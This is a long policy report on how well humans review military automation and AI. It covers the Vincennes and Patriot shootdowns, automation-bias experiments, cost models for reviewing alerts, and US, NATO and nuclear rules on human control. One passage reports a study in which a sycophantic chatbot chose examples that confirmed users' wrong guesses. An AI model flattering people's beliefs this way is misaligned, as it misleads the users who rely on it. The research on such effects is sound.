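On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code.

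The crew came to believe the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others called out that the approaching aircraft was descending towards the ship, while their own equipment showed it climbing. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. Fogarty concluded that stress may have led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

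Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's findings fit that description only loosely. Aegis supplied the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder code, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small display during a battle. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless, but this did not affect the decision to fire.

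### A wrong classification and a trusting crew, 2003

Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad. The Tornado also did not reply to the battery's signal asking it to identify itself as friendly, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in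 recognising false alarms. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the initial error, and an established habit of relying on the automatic settings made that error less likely to be corrected.

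Such accidents were more likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With that many friendly flights, even a very low false alarm rate gave the batteries many chances to make a fatal mistake.

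The Vincennes crew relied too little on their computer and the Patriot crew too much, so a general instruction to trust or distrust the computer could have prevented only one of these accidents. A quick, independent source of information about the aircraft might have prevented both.

### What air defence operators can know

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, looked for the same problems across air defence systems. They catalogued 28 systems from around the world and analysed well-known failures, including the loss of Flight 655. Air defence systems are good evidence about human supervision of machines because armed forces have used them for decades. The paper cites an estimate that 89 countries operate them.

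The University of Hertfordshire's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050* concludes that automation has, under some conditions, already made human control over particular decisions to use force essentially meaningless. According to a summary of the study, operators fill "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex roles". They do not understand the situation or how the system reaches its decisions well enough, and they have too little time to think.

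The people in this study were trained crews using real equipment, so they resemble missile-warning officers more closely than any experiment's volunteers do. But the study is qualitative and draws heavily on failures. It can show how human review fails but not how often, because cases where an operator corrects the machine don't lead to public inquiries. Experiments can count both the errors that operators catch and the ones they miss.

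### Aircraft identification with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but chose at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, regardless of the description.

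Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore make people overconfident in AI, and they may learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

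Some participants switched to the right answer, so not every switch shows automation bias. Participants also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly on average, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's. Trained officers can usually identify more aircraft than that, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often officers would switch.

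In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. In only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

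The cadets also paid attention to the adviser's test record. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging if such descriptions are true, but a misleading test report could influence them in the same way. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it gave the cadets no advantage.

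Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The paper says this figure covers only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But the 236 cadets judged 1,180 easier aircraft, and about 44% of those judgements came with AI advice. That makes about 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the results, so the totals seem to include people who already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice, so the real rate of excessive distrust may be much lower.

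The cadets are the experimental group most similar to trained watch officers. They had military training, knew more about AI than the public and scored 77% in the practice rounds. But their average age was under 23, they did not have years of experience standing watch, and they faced no consequences for a mistake. The researchers also surveyed them three years after surveying the public, and many people gained experience with AI in that time, so military training may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

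The experiment may also understate how much people trust a good tool, because its adviser was wrong about half the time, while a working ship detector might be right for hours. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Improving a machine can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Vasankari, a former naval officer, addresses a similar "reliability-oversight paradox" in the dissertation *War Machine Learning* (2026) and proposes replacing simple oversight with a model of human support.

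### How chatbot users check answers

Chatbots make review harder because a fluent answer shows few signs of error. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 people. They adapted a test whose questions tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. In a typical question of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five.

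Some participants worked alone, while others could consult an AI chatbot and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

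The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time. Accuracy fell by only 15 points because some people never asked the chatbot and others would have been wrong without it. Shaw and Nave added time pressure in one experiment, and payment for correct answers with immediate feedback in another. Neither experiment removed the effect, though payment and feedback may have weakened it.

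In the Princeton study *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 online participants to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The first set was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers were even. Participants told a chatbot their guess, received another set that obeyed the rule, and guessed again.

The choice of examples made a large difference. Someone who guessed "numbers that increase by two" would gain confidence from 8-10-12, although that set also fits the real rule. A set such as 2-8-14 would show that the guess was wrong. With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when sets were drawn from a list regardless of the participant's guess and 14.1% when sets were chosen to contradict it.

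Batista and Griffiths explain the result with probability theory. If a chatbot selects examples to fit a person's guess, and the person treats each example as independent evidence, they will become surer of the guess even if they reason perfectly.

Both groups of participants were quite different from trained watch officers. They were members of the public solving short puzzles, and most of the Princeton volunteers finished in about five minutes. Officers know their subject, work in teams and can be held responsible for mistakes. They also get tired, answer to superiors, work under time pressure, and may see the same tool give good answers for months. The effects may therefore be larger or smaller for officers. According to Defense One, a news site that covers the US military, there is little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect the people who use them.

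### What review costs

Even a reviewer who trusts the machine exactly as much as it deserves will reject some correct alerts. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, calculated this cost for an invented system that protects computer networks. The software detects 98.4% of attacks and raises an alert on 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share *p* of the alerts, and the software acts on the rest automatically. The model assumes that analysts approve 90% of the true alerts they see and 5% of the false ones:

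attacks acted on = 0.984 × (0.90 × p + 1 − p)

harmless events acted on = 0.143 × (0.05 × p + 1 − p)

The last two columns of the table show the results applied to 10,000 events, of which 200 are attacks at the model's base rate of 2%.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on | Attacks, of 200 | False actions, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% | 194 | 1,235 |
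| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% | 192 | 1,068 |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% | 177 | 70 |

Moving from 12% to full review prevents about 1,165 false actions but results in 17 more missed attacks, or about 68 false actions prevented for each additional attack missed. That may be an excellent trade-off if each action means sending a patrol aircraft, but it is a poor one if an attack could sink a ship and a false action leads only to a second satellite image.

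The two formulas in Aljumaily and colleagues' paper don't establish its conclusion that the best amount of review lies between none and all, because both results change linearly with the amount of review. If preventing 68 false actions outweighs missing one attack, reviewing everything is best, and otherwise reviewing nothing is. A middle amount could be best if analysts checked the most doubtful alerts first or made more mistakes as their workload grew. The model omits both effects, and the paper lists them among its limitations.

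The loss of detection follows from an assumption in the model, not from observations of analysts. If reviewers can only approve or reject alerts that the software would otherwise act on, any reviewer who makes mistakes will lower detection. The model also assumes that automatic action always works. Allowing reviewers to "look again" would reduce the loss because a doubtful true alert could stay open until better evidence arrived. Real reviewers may also catch fewer false alerts than the model suggests, since a sunlit cloud that triggers a false alert may mislead a person looking at the same image.

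### What makes review useful

Showing reviewers raw evidence from another source is the best-supported way to help them catch machine errors. In the Princeton experiment, people who received examples unrelated to their guess found the rule five times as often as those using the ordinary chatbot. In June 1980, officers recognized that NORAD's missile counts were false partly because they could see data directly from the sensors. For ships, the equivalent is checking a radar detection against a photograph. The reviewer needs to be able to open the photograph itself, because another program's description of it could add an error.

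The case for recording a judgement before seeing the machine's answer is weaker. Talbert recommends it, and every participant in the aircraft experiments did it. Most kept their first answer after seeing the AI's advice. The Wharton participants could ask the chatbot before forming any view, and they usually accepted its errors. This suggests that answering first may help, but the tasks and people also differed. Neither aircraft study included a group that saw the AI's advice first, so neither can show how much the order matters. A first judgement also helps only if the officer has enough information to make one.

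Planted test cases measure whether reviewers are still checking. Airport security services already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A ship-surveillance centre could similarly add false detections to its queue, and hide some real ships from the detector to see whether anyone finds them. If an officer rejected 80 of 100 planted false alerts, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 71% and 87%. The Wharton results suggest that feedback on such cases would help somewhat but not eliminate excessive trust.

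Simple arithmetic shows why analysts' workload should be limited. The hypothetical detector in the discussion of rare threats produced 509 alerts, which would take one analyst about 25 hours to check at three minutes each. In an eight-hour shift, the analyst would have to skip most of them or spend less than a minute on each. There is little direct evidence here on where to set the limit, because Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that analysts stay equally accurate however many alerts they check. A centre could find its own limit by comparing the share of planted cases its analysts catch on quiet and busy shifts.

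The Tornado inquiry provides the clearest evidence for a protected right to delay, because its board thought that waiting would probably have corrected the classification. A last-minute check also stopped US forces from boarding a Chinese ship in 2026. With a protected right to delay, an officer who asks for more evidence in good faith does not suffer for it later, even if the alert proves real. Without that protection, approving may be safer for the officer's career. The right needs a time limit because an enemy could exploit a crew that always waits.

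Reviewers should also know how the software performed in tests and which kinds of cases those tests covered. The cadets' response to the adviser's test record suggests that trained people would use this information. An officer learns more from "missed 30 of 100 small wooden boats in rough seas" than from "extensively tested".

### Hours for a ship, minutes for a missile

Suppose an unmatched vessel is 40 nautical miles from an undersea cable and moving towards it at eight knots, so it will arrive in five hours. An analyst looks at the radar image and writes "probably a trawler". The software then shows its own label, "cargo ship", with a score of 85%. Because the labels differ, the analyst orders an optical image, which arrives two hours later. The ship is still 24 nautical miles from the cable, so a commander can send a patrol if the image shows something suspicious. The review used one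 optical image and two of the five hours of warning.

For an intercontinental missile with a flight time of 30 minutes, the crew would have to prepare most of the review in advance.

| Safeguard | Ship | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from another source | Order a photograph or send an aircraft | Open the raw infrared scans at once and compare them with radar after 10 to 15 minutes |
| Judgement before the machine's answer | Write down a probable type and the reason for it | Hide the software's threat label for 20 seconds while an officer records a first view |
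| Planted test cases | Mix them into the daily queue | Use a separate copy of the system, so that test data cannot reach live command posts as it did in 1979 |
| Limited workload | Cap the number of alerts per shift and pass doubtful ones to a colleague | Give one officer the satellite data and another the radar data |
| Right to delay | Wait for the next image while the ship remains within reach | Require radar confirmation before irreversible steps, where the flight time allows it |

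Hiding the threat label for 20 seconds would use about 1% of an intercontinental missile's flight time. Waiting for radar would use up to half of it, which leaders might accept before a decision that could kill millions. For a missile launched from a submarine near the coast, the same wait could leave no time to respond. Planners must decide beforehand whether possibly losing the ability to retaliate is a smaller risk than acting on one type of sensor, because an officer facing the warning won't have time to settle that question.

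If an interceptor crew has less than a second per missile, a person asked to approve each shot has no time to check it. People can still review the firing rules in advance, test them against recordings that include friendly aircraft, and decide when the system may fire automatically. During an attack, it might help to have an officer watch for one specific fault, such as friendly aircraft appearing as missiles, with the authority to stop firing. The Patriot accidents show why that officer would need a working link to the wider air picture.

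### A trial of people, machines and both

A decisive trial would give the same cases to serving watch officers alone, to the software alone, and to officers using the software. Half of the officers using the software would see its answer first, and the other half would record their own judgement before seeing it. All the officers would have the same raw sensor data and deadline.

A trial should use the software's real mistakes at their usual frequency. If the software were wrong half the time, as in the aircraft experiments, officers would soon learn to distrust it. But a realistic error rate requires a long trial. Suppose the software misidentifies a ship's type in 5% of cases, and testers want to know whether recording a judgement first raises the share of these errors that officers catch from 60% to 75%. The testers would need about 150 errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting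 the improvement by the usual statistical standard. That means about 3,000 cases per group, or 100 for each of 30 officers.

Testers would count the machine errors officers corrected, the correct machine answers officers wrongly changed, and the threats that neither the officers nor the software found. They would report the results separately for quiet and busy shifts. A missile-warning version of the test would use recorded launches, past false alarms and simulated attacks, with crews working under time pressure and some radar data arriving late. It could measure how crews handle those cases, but not how they would behave if they believed a nuclear attack was real.

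Officers using the software should be compared with officers working alone or the software working alone, whichever performs better. If officers using the software missed fewer threats and took fewer false actions than either, the review would be worth the time it takes. If the software did just as well by itself, the officers would only add delay, and their time would be better spent on cases the software handles badly. If officers did best without the software, commanders should keep it out of that task, or at least hide its answer until the officer has decided.

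## What laws and military rules require

Military rules on AI require the most when software controls a weapon and much less when it only informs a person's decision, as most ship detectors and missile-warning tools do. The law of armed conflict and a few US statutes bind the armed forces, but most other rules are policies that governments can change. None of the main rules sets a numerical limit on missed targets or false alarms.

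### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US rule on weapons that can choose their own targets. It binds the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands, but not the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

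All these weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected and stays within the time and area its commander intended. The directive lets officials decide how much confidence is sufficient. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or ask its operator for instructions. Programmes must also watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing.

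Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. These officials approve a type of weapon, not each attack. The weapon's design must also let the people in charge of it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. That phrase has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the weapon operates.

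Officials sometimes describe the written rule as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cites Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 version, points out that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The 2023 version keeps the same approach, permitting an autonomous weapon that passes the senior review or qualifies for an exemption.

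One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. Such a weapon needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it aims only at objects such as missiles, but it must still pass the tests. A Patriot battery defending a base fits this description. The exemption allows the weapon to be far from the base it protects, but Golden Dome's interceptors would defend a whole country from orbit, which is not obviously the "local defense" that the directive requires.

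The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is probably still the latest public version.

### Tools that only inform a decision

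Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover software that marks ships for an analyst or labels a missile track for a duty officer.

Whether the directive applies is less clear once the tool is connected to a weapon. Suppose the Navy uses the same ship detector in three ways. The directive does not apply when the detector sends its results to an analyst, and it applies in full when the detector sits inside an anti-ship missile and selects which ship to hit. In the third case, the detector sends coordinates to a command system, an officer approves them, and a missile flies to that spot. The missile is then a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target, and it needs no senior review. It is unclear from the directive's main provisions whether the detector is part of the weapon or only a source of intelligence.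 If it is only a source, the directive does not require anyone to test how often the detector mistakes a ferry for a warship, though the department's separate manual on AI testing might.

Just Security identifies this weakness in the directive, which concentrates on the weapon itself even though AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, as in the war with Iran. The limits on what an operator may select are also loose, and an operator can authorise an attack on a group such as a "particular flotilla of enemy vessels". Just Security asks what a swarm of drones should do if a group of tanks has scattered in the 20 minutes since it was detected. At sea, ships moving at 15 knots could each travel five nautical miles in that time. The drones would have to work out which ships belonged to the flotilla, and satellite software easily confuses ships of similar size.

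CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring the detector under the directive's testing rules. It would also make it harder to decide what counts as a weapon, because the same map of ships may be used in a rescue, a fisheries patrol or a missile strike. A narrower rule could require evidence of the detector's error rates before anyone uses its output to choose a target, without classifying every ship map as a weapon.

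Recent Pentagon guidance on defending against drones relies on the existing boundary between weapons and other systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that asks lawyers to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This makes sense for a microphone that detects propeller noise, but less sense for a trained model that identifies hostile drones, because a crew may fire based on its output.

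The US Coast Guard is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose AI rules depend on how people use the output. The department forbids officials to rely on AI alone for arrests, searches or seizures, and requires human oversight when AI is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as safety or critical infrastructure. These rules should cover a cutter crew deciding whether to search a ship that software has flagged. However, MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of these requirements, including the prohibitions, if the exception is lawful, fits governmentwide policy and has documented reasons.

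### Nuclear promises and how a warning is made

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Biden administration policy statement, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order, because a missile warning may be the main information a president has. But the review did not define what the person in the loop must do. An officer who approved a software-generated warning in ten seconds, without seeing the infrared images behind it, might satisfy the wording.

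Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement is not a treaty, provides no way to check that either side keeps to it, and does not mention early warning.

Suppose software misreads sunlight on clouds and reports 200 missiles with 99% confidence. The president consults advisers, considers the evidence on the screen and orders a retaliatory strike. The order would comply with the Lima statement because a human controlled the decision, even though it was based on the software's error. Preventing this requires rules about the warning itself, such as how testers measure its errors, which independent sensor must confirm it and what raw data the officers see.

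Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists are the working of the weapons, the checks that an order comes from a legitimate authority, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. Although the section is law, its declaration of policy sets no test for software developers to meet, and its list of safeguards does not include missile warning.

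In October 2024 the Biden administration had also turned the 2022 promise into an instruction. A framework issued with its National Security Memorandum-25 forbade agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which probably includes the framework. If so, it removes the most specific public instruction protecting the human role in warning, though this does not show that the United States intends to automate nuclear launches. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, so an unpublished replacement may exist.

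The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, could make part of the promise binding. It would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A ban on AI launch decisions would still allow software to produce the warning that leads a president to launch.

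The draft goes further on conventional weapons. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require ways for an operator to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records could be more useful to researchers than another commitment to human control, because they might show how often people catch machine errors. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check these systems, although this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress had not finished the act by early December 2026.

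### Allies, Russia and rules between countries

In a 2022 paper for a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The UK's defence AI strategy of the same year also promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts weapons with some autonomous functions under human command.

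Russia did not join the 2022 paper or the Lima statement. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and opposed a new treaty. Those talks have lasted more than a decade, and Just Security attributes their lack of progress partly to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is.

NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021 and kept in its revised 2024 strategy, are not limited to weapons, so they also cover ship detectors and warning tools. They require clearly defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. But they are political commitments, and each member decides how to apply them. The UK has gone further with a 2024 directive that binds its defence ministry and applies to AI across defence.

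The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, also covers more than weapons. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. The endorsing countries agree to test military AI rigorously for defined uses, train personnel to understand its limits and reduce automation bias, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications. The declaration is not legally binding. Its first version included the promise of human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the November 2023 version omitted it.

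The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it exempts AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover a military warning system. If a company sells the same ship detector to a navy and a fisheries inspectorate, the act covers only the inspectorate's use. Even then, the strictest duties apply only to uses that the act classes as high-risk, and finding fishing boats from space is not clearly one of them.

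### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict regulates the decision to attack, whatever technology produced the information. The 1977 treaty Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual requires feasible precautions to verify targets. For attacks at sea, the San Remo Manual, which legal experts published in 1994, calls for all feasible measures to check for ships or other objects that are not lawful targets.

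How much verification is feasible depends on the time and sources available. A commander with hours to decide can usually order another image, and one who doesn't because software shows "warship, 95%" would find it hard to argue that verification was impossible. An air defence crew with one minute to decide can do less. The law requires reasonable effort but sets no error rate or testing method, so it gives developers little guidance on when a tool is good enough.

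Boarding a merchant ship is not an attack, so the duty to verify targets would not have applied to the planned boarding of the Chinese ship in spring 2026. The law of the sea and the law of naval warfare generally require reasonable grounds for suspicion before a warship stops and searches a foreign vessel without its government's consent. Neither specifies when a chatbot's conclusion counts as reasonable grounds.

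### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). It binds the department's own organisations and covers office software as well as military operations. Under the strategy, the newest commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release. The strategy also treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than AI that does not behave exactly as intended.

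The strategy lists testing and certification among the processes that can block rapid use, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 and the manual on AI testing are department policies, so the board could in principle waive parts of them, but not the statute that requires operational testing of major weapons before full production. The strategy also opens the department's data to more AI projects and requires officials to justify refusing to share it. Under the strategy, contracts should also let the military use AI products for any lawful purpose.

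That last demand became the main issue in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed any lawful use and sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The June memorandum later directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. Suppliers' terms of use are therefore becoming less effective at limiting military AI.

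Supporters of the strategy have serious reasons for it. The June memorandum argues that bureaucracy has slowed the adoption of AI while rivals deploy their own with little regard for human oversight. It predicts that AI will protect troops and help them carry out precise operations with less harm to civilians. Delay can also lead to deaths. If approval of a better detector takes a year, crews will miss boats during that year that it would have found. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum applies this reasoning by telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.

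This argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm and crews quickly learn whether the software was right, as when a navy tests a new ship detector alongside the old one. It is weakest in missile warning, where crews have no real attacks to learn from.

The June memorandum requires agencies to use reliable and controllable AI. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing it. White House officials are to review the methods before they are published "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. The memorandum does not require a person to approve any particular kind of AI output. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, expects that AI may one day determine which targets to hit. He told a conference that people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be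 delivered".

A GAO review published on 14 October 2026 suggests that the Pentagon applies its existing guidance unevenly. GAO surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects that do work such as identifying targets and processing surveillance data. Officials on six projects had identified risks in using them in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten cannot represent the rest. The principles come from a 2021 memo, and "it's not a department instruction", said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. The division that teaches staff how to apply the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

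### No common standard for checking AI-generated information

The officials who described the Chinese ship case to Lillis and Cohen said that no single standard governs how the military verifies AI-generated information. US intelligence agencies' existing rules partly fill this gap by requiring analysts to describe their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. An analyst who followed these rules would have to state what supported the claim about nuclear components. But the rules were written for human analysis, and a chatbot can produce a report with the expected headings and source descriptions even if nobody has checked them.

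Pentagon software teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified input under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code must go through the same or similar review and security tests as human-written code. A person must approve changes to functions that affect safety or security, and the team must record which AI models and versions it used.

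The same approach could work for intelligence. A report would mark each AI-generated claim as unverified until an analyst had compared it with the original source, and it would name the analyst and the model version. A claim about a ship's cargo is harder to check than code, which programmers can test by running it, so the rule would need to specify the evidence required, such as the exact line of a manifest. It would also need an emergency version that lets officers pass on unverified warnings if they label them as unverified.

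### The proposal for fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s under former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and in 2021 Congress ordered another, to include warning systems. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, called for every country with nuclear weapons to carry out new reviews that take account of AI.

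The proposal covers more than the launch order, because AI may also enter nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and software that helps leaders compare options. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, questions what human control means if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or have so little time that they must. She also notes that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of specialist.

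For missile warning, such a team could trace one invented alert from the satellite to the president. It would identify every point where a model filtered data, assigned a label or wrote a summary, and consider what would happen if the model were wrong. This could reveal faults that testing each component would miss, such as NORAD's faulty chip in 1980, when the sensors and analysis were sound.

Secrecy is an obstacle because reviewers need access to some of a government's most sensitive systems and cannot publish what they find. Rivals would have to trust each other's assurances. A periodic review may also be out of date soon after it ends if engineers update the models every few days, and supporters of faster adoption could object that it would delay useful tools. Reviewers also could not certify that a warning system almost never misses an attack.

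Governments could reduce some of these problems by requiring a short review with each change to a model that affects nuclear warning, and a full review every few years. They could publish the reviewers' questions and the number of unfixed faults without describing the faults. Rivals would still keep secrets from each other, but each country has its own reasons to avoid a false warning. The greater doubt is whether leaders would act on the findings, since no one has to fix the faults unless a law or an order requires it.

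### Duties, policies and gaps

| Status | Rule | Testing | Human approval | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Law of armed conflict | No set method | People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target | How reliable an AI tool must be |
| Statute that declares policy | US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | None specified | People must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision | How software produces a warning |
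| Binding inside the Pentagon, which can change it | Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests of weapons | Senior approval of most autonomous weapons; "appropriate" judgement in use | Tools that only inform |
| Policy or political promise | 2022 and 2024 nuclear statements | None | Human control over nuclear use; the 2022 wording includes "informing" | What the person must see or check |
| Policy or political promise | NATO principles and the 2023 declaration | Testing throughout a system's life | General oversight | Enforcement |
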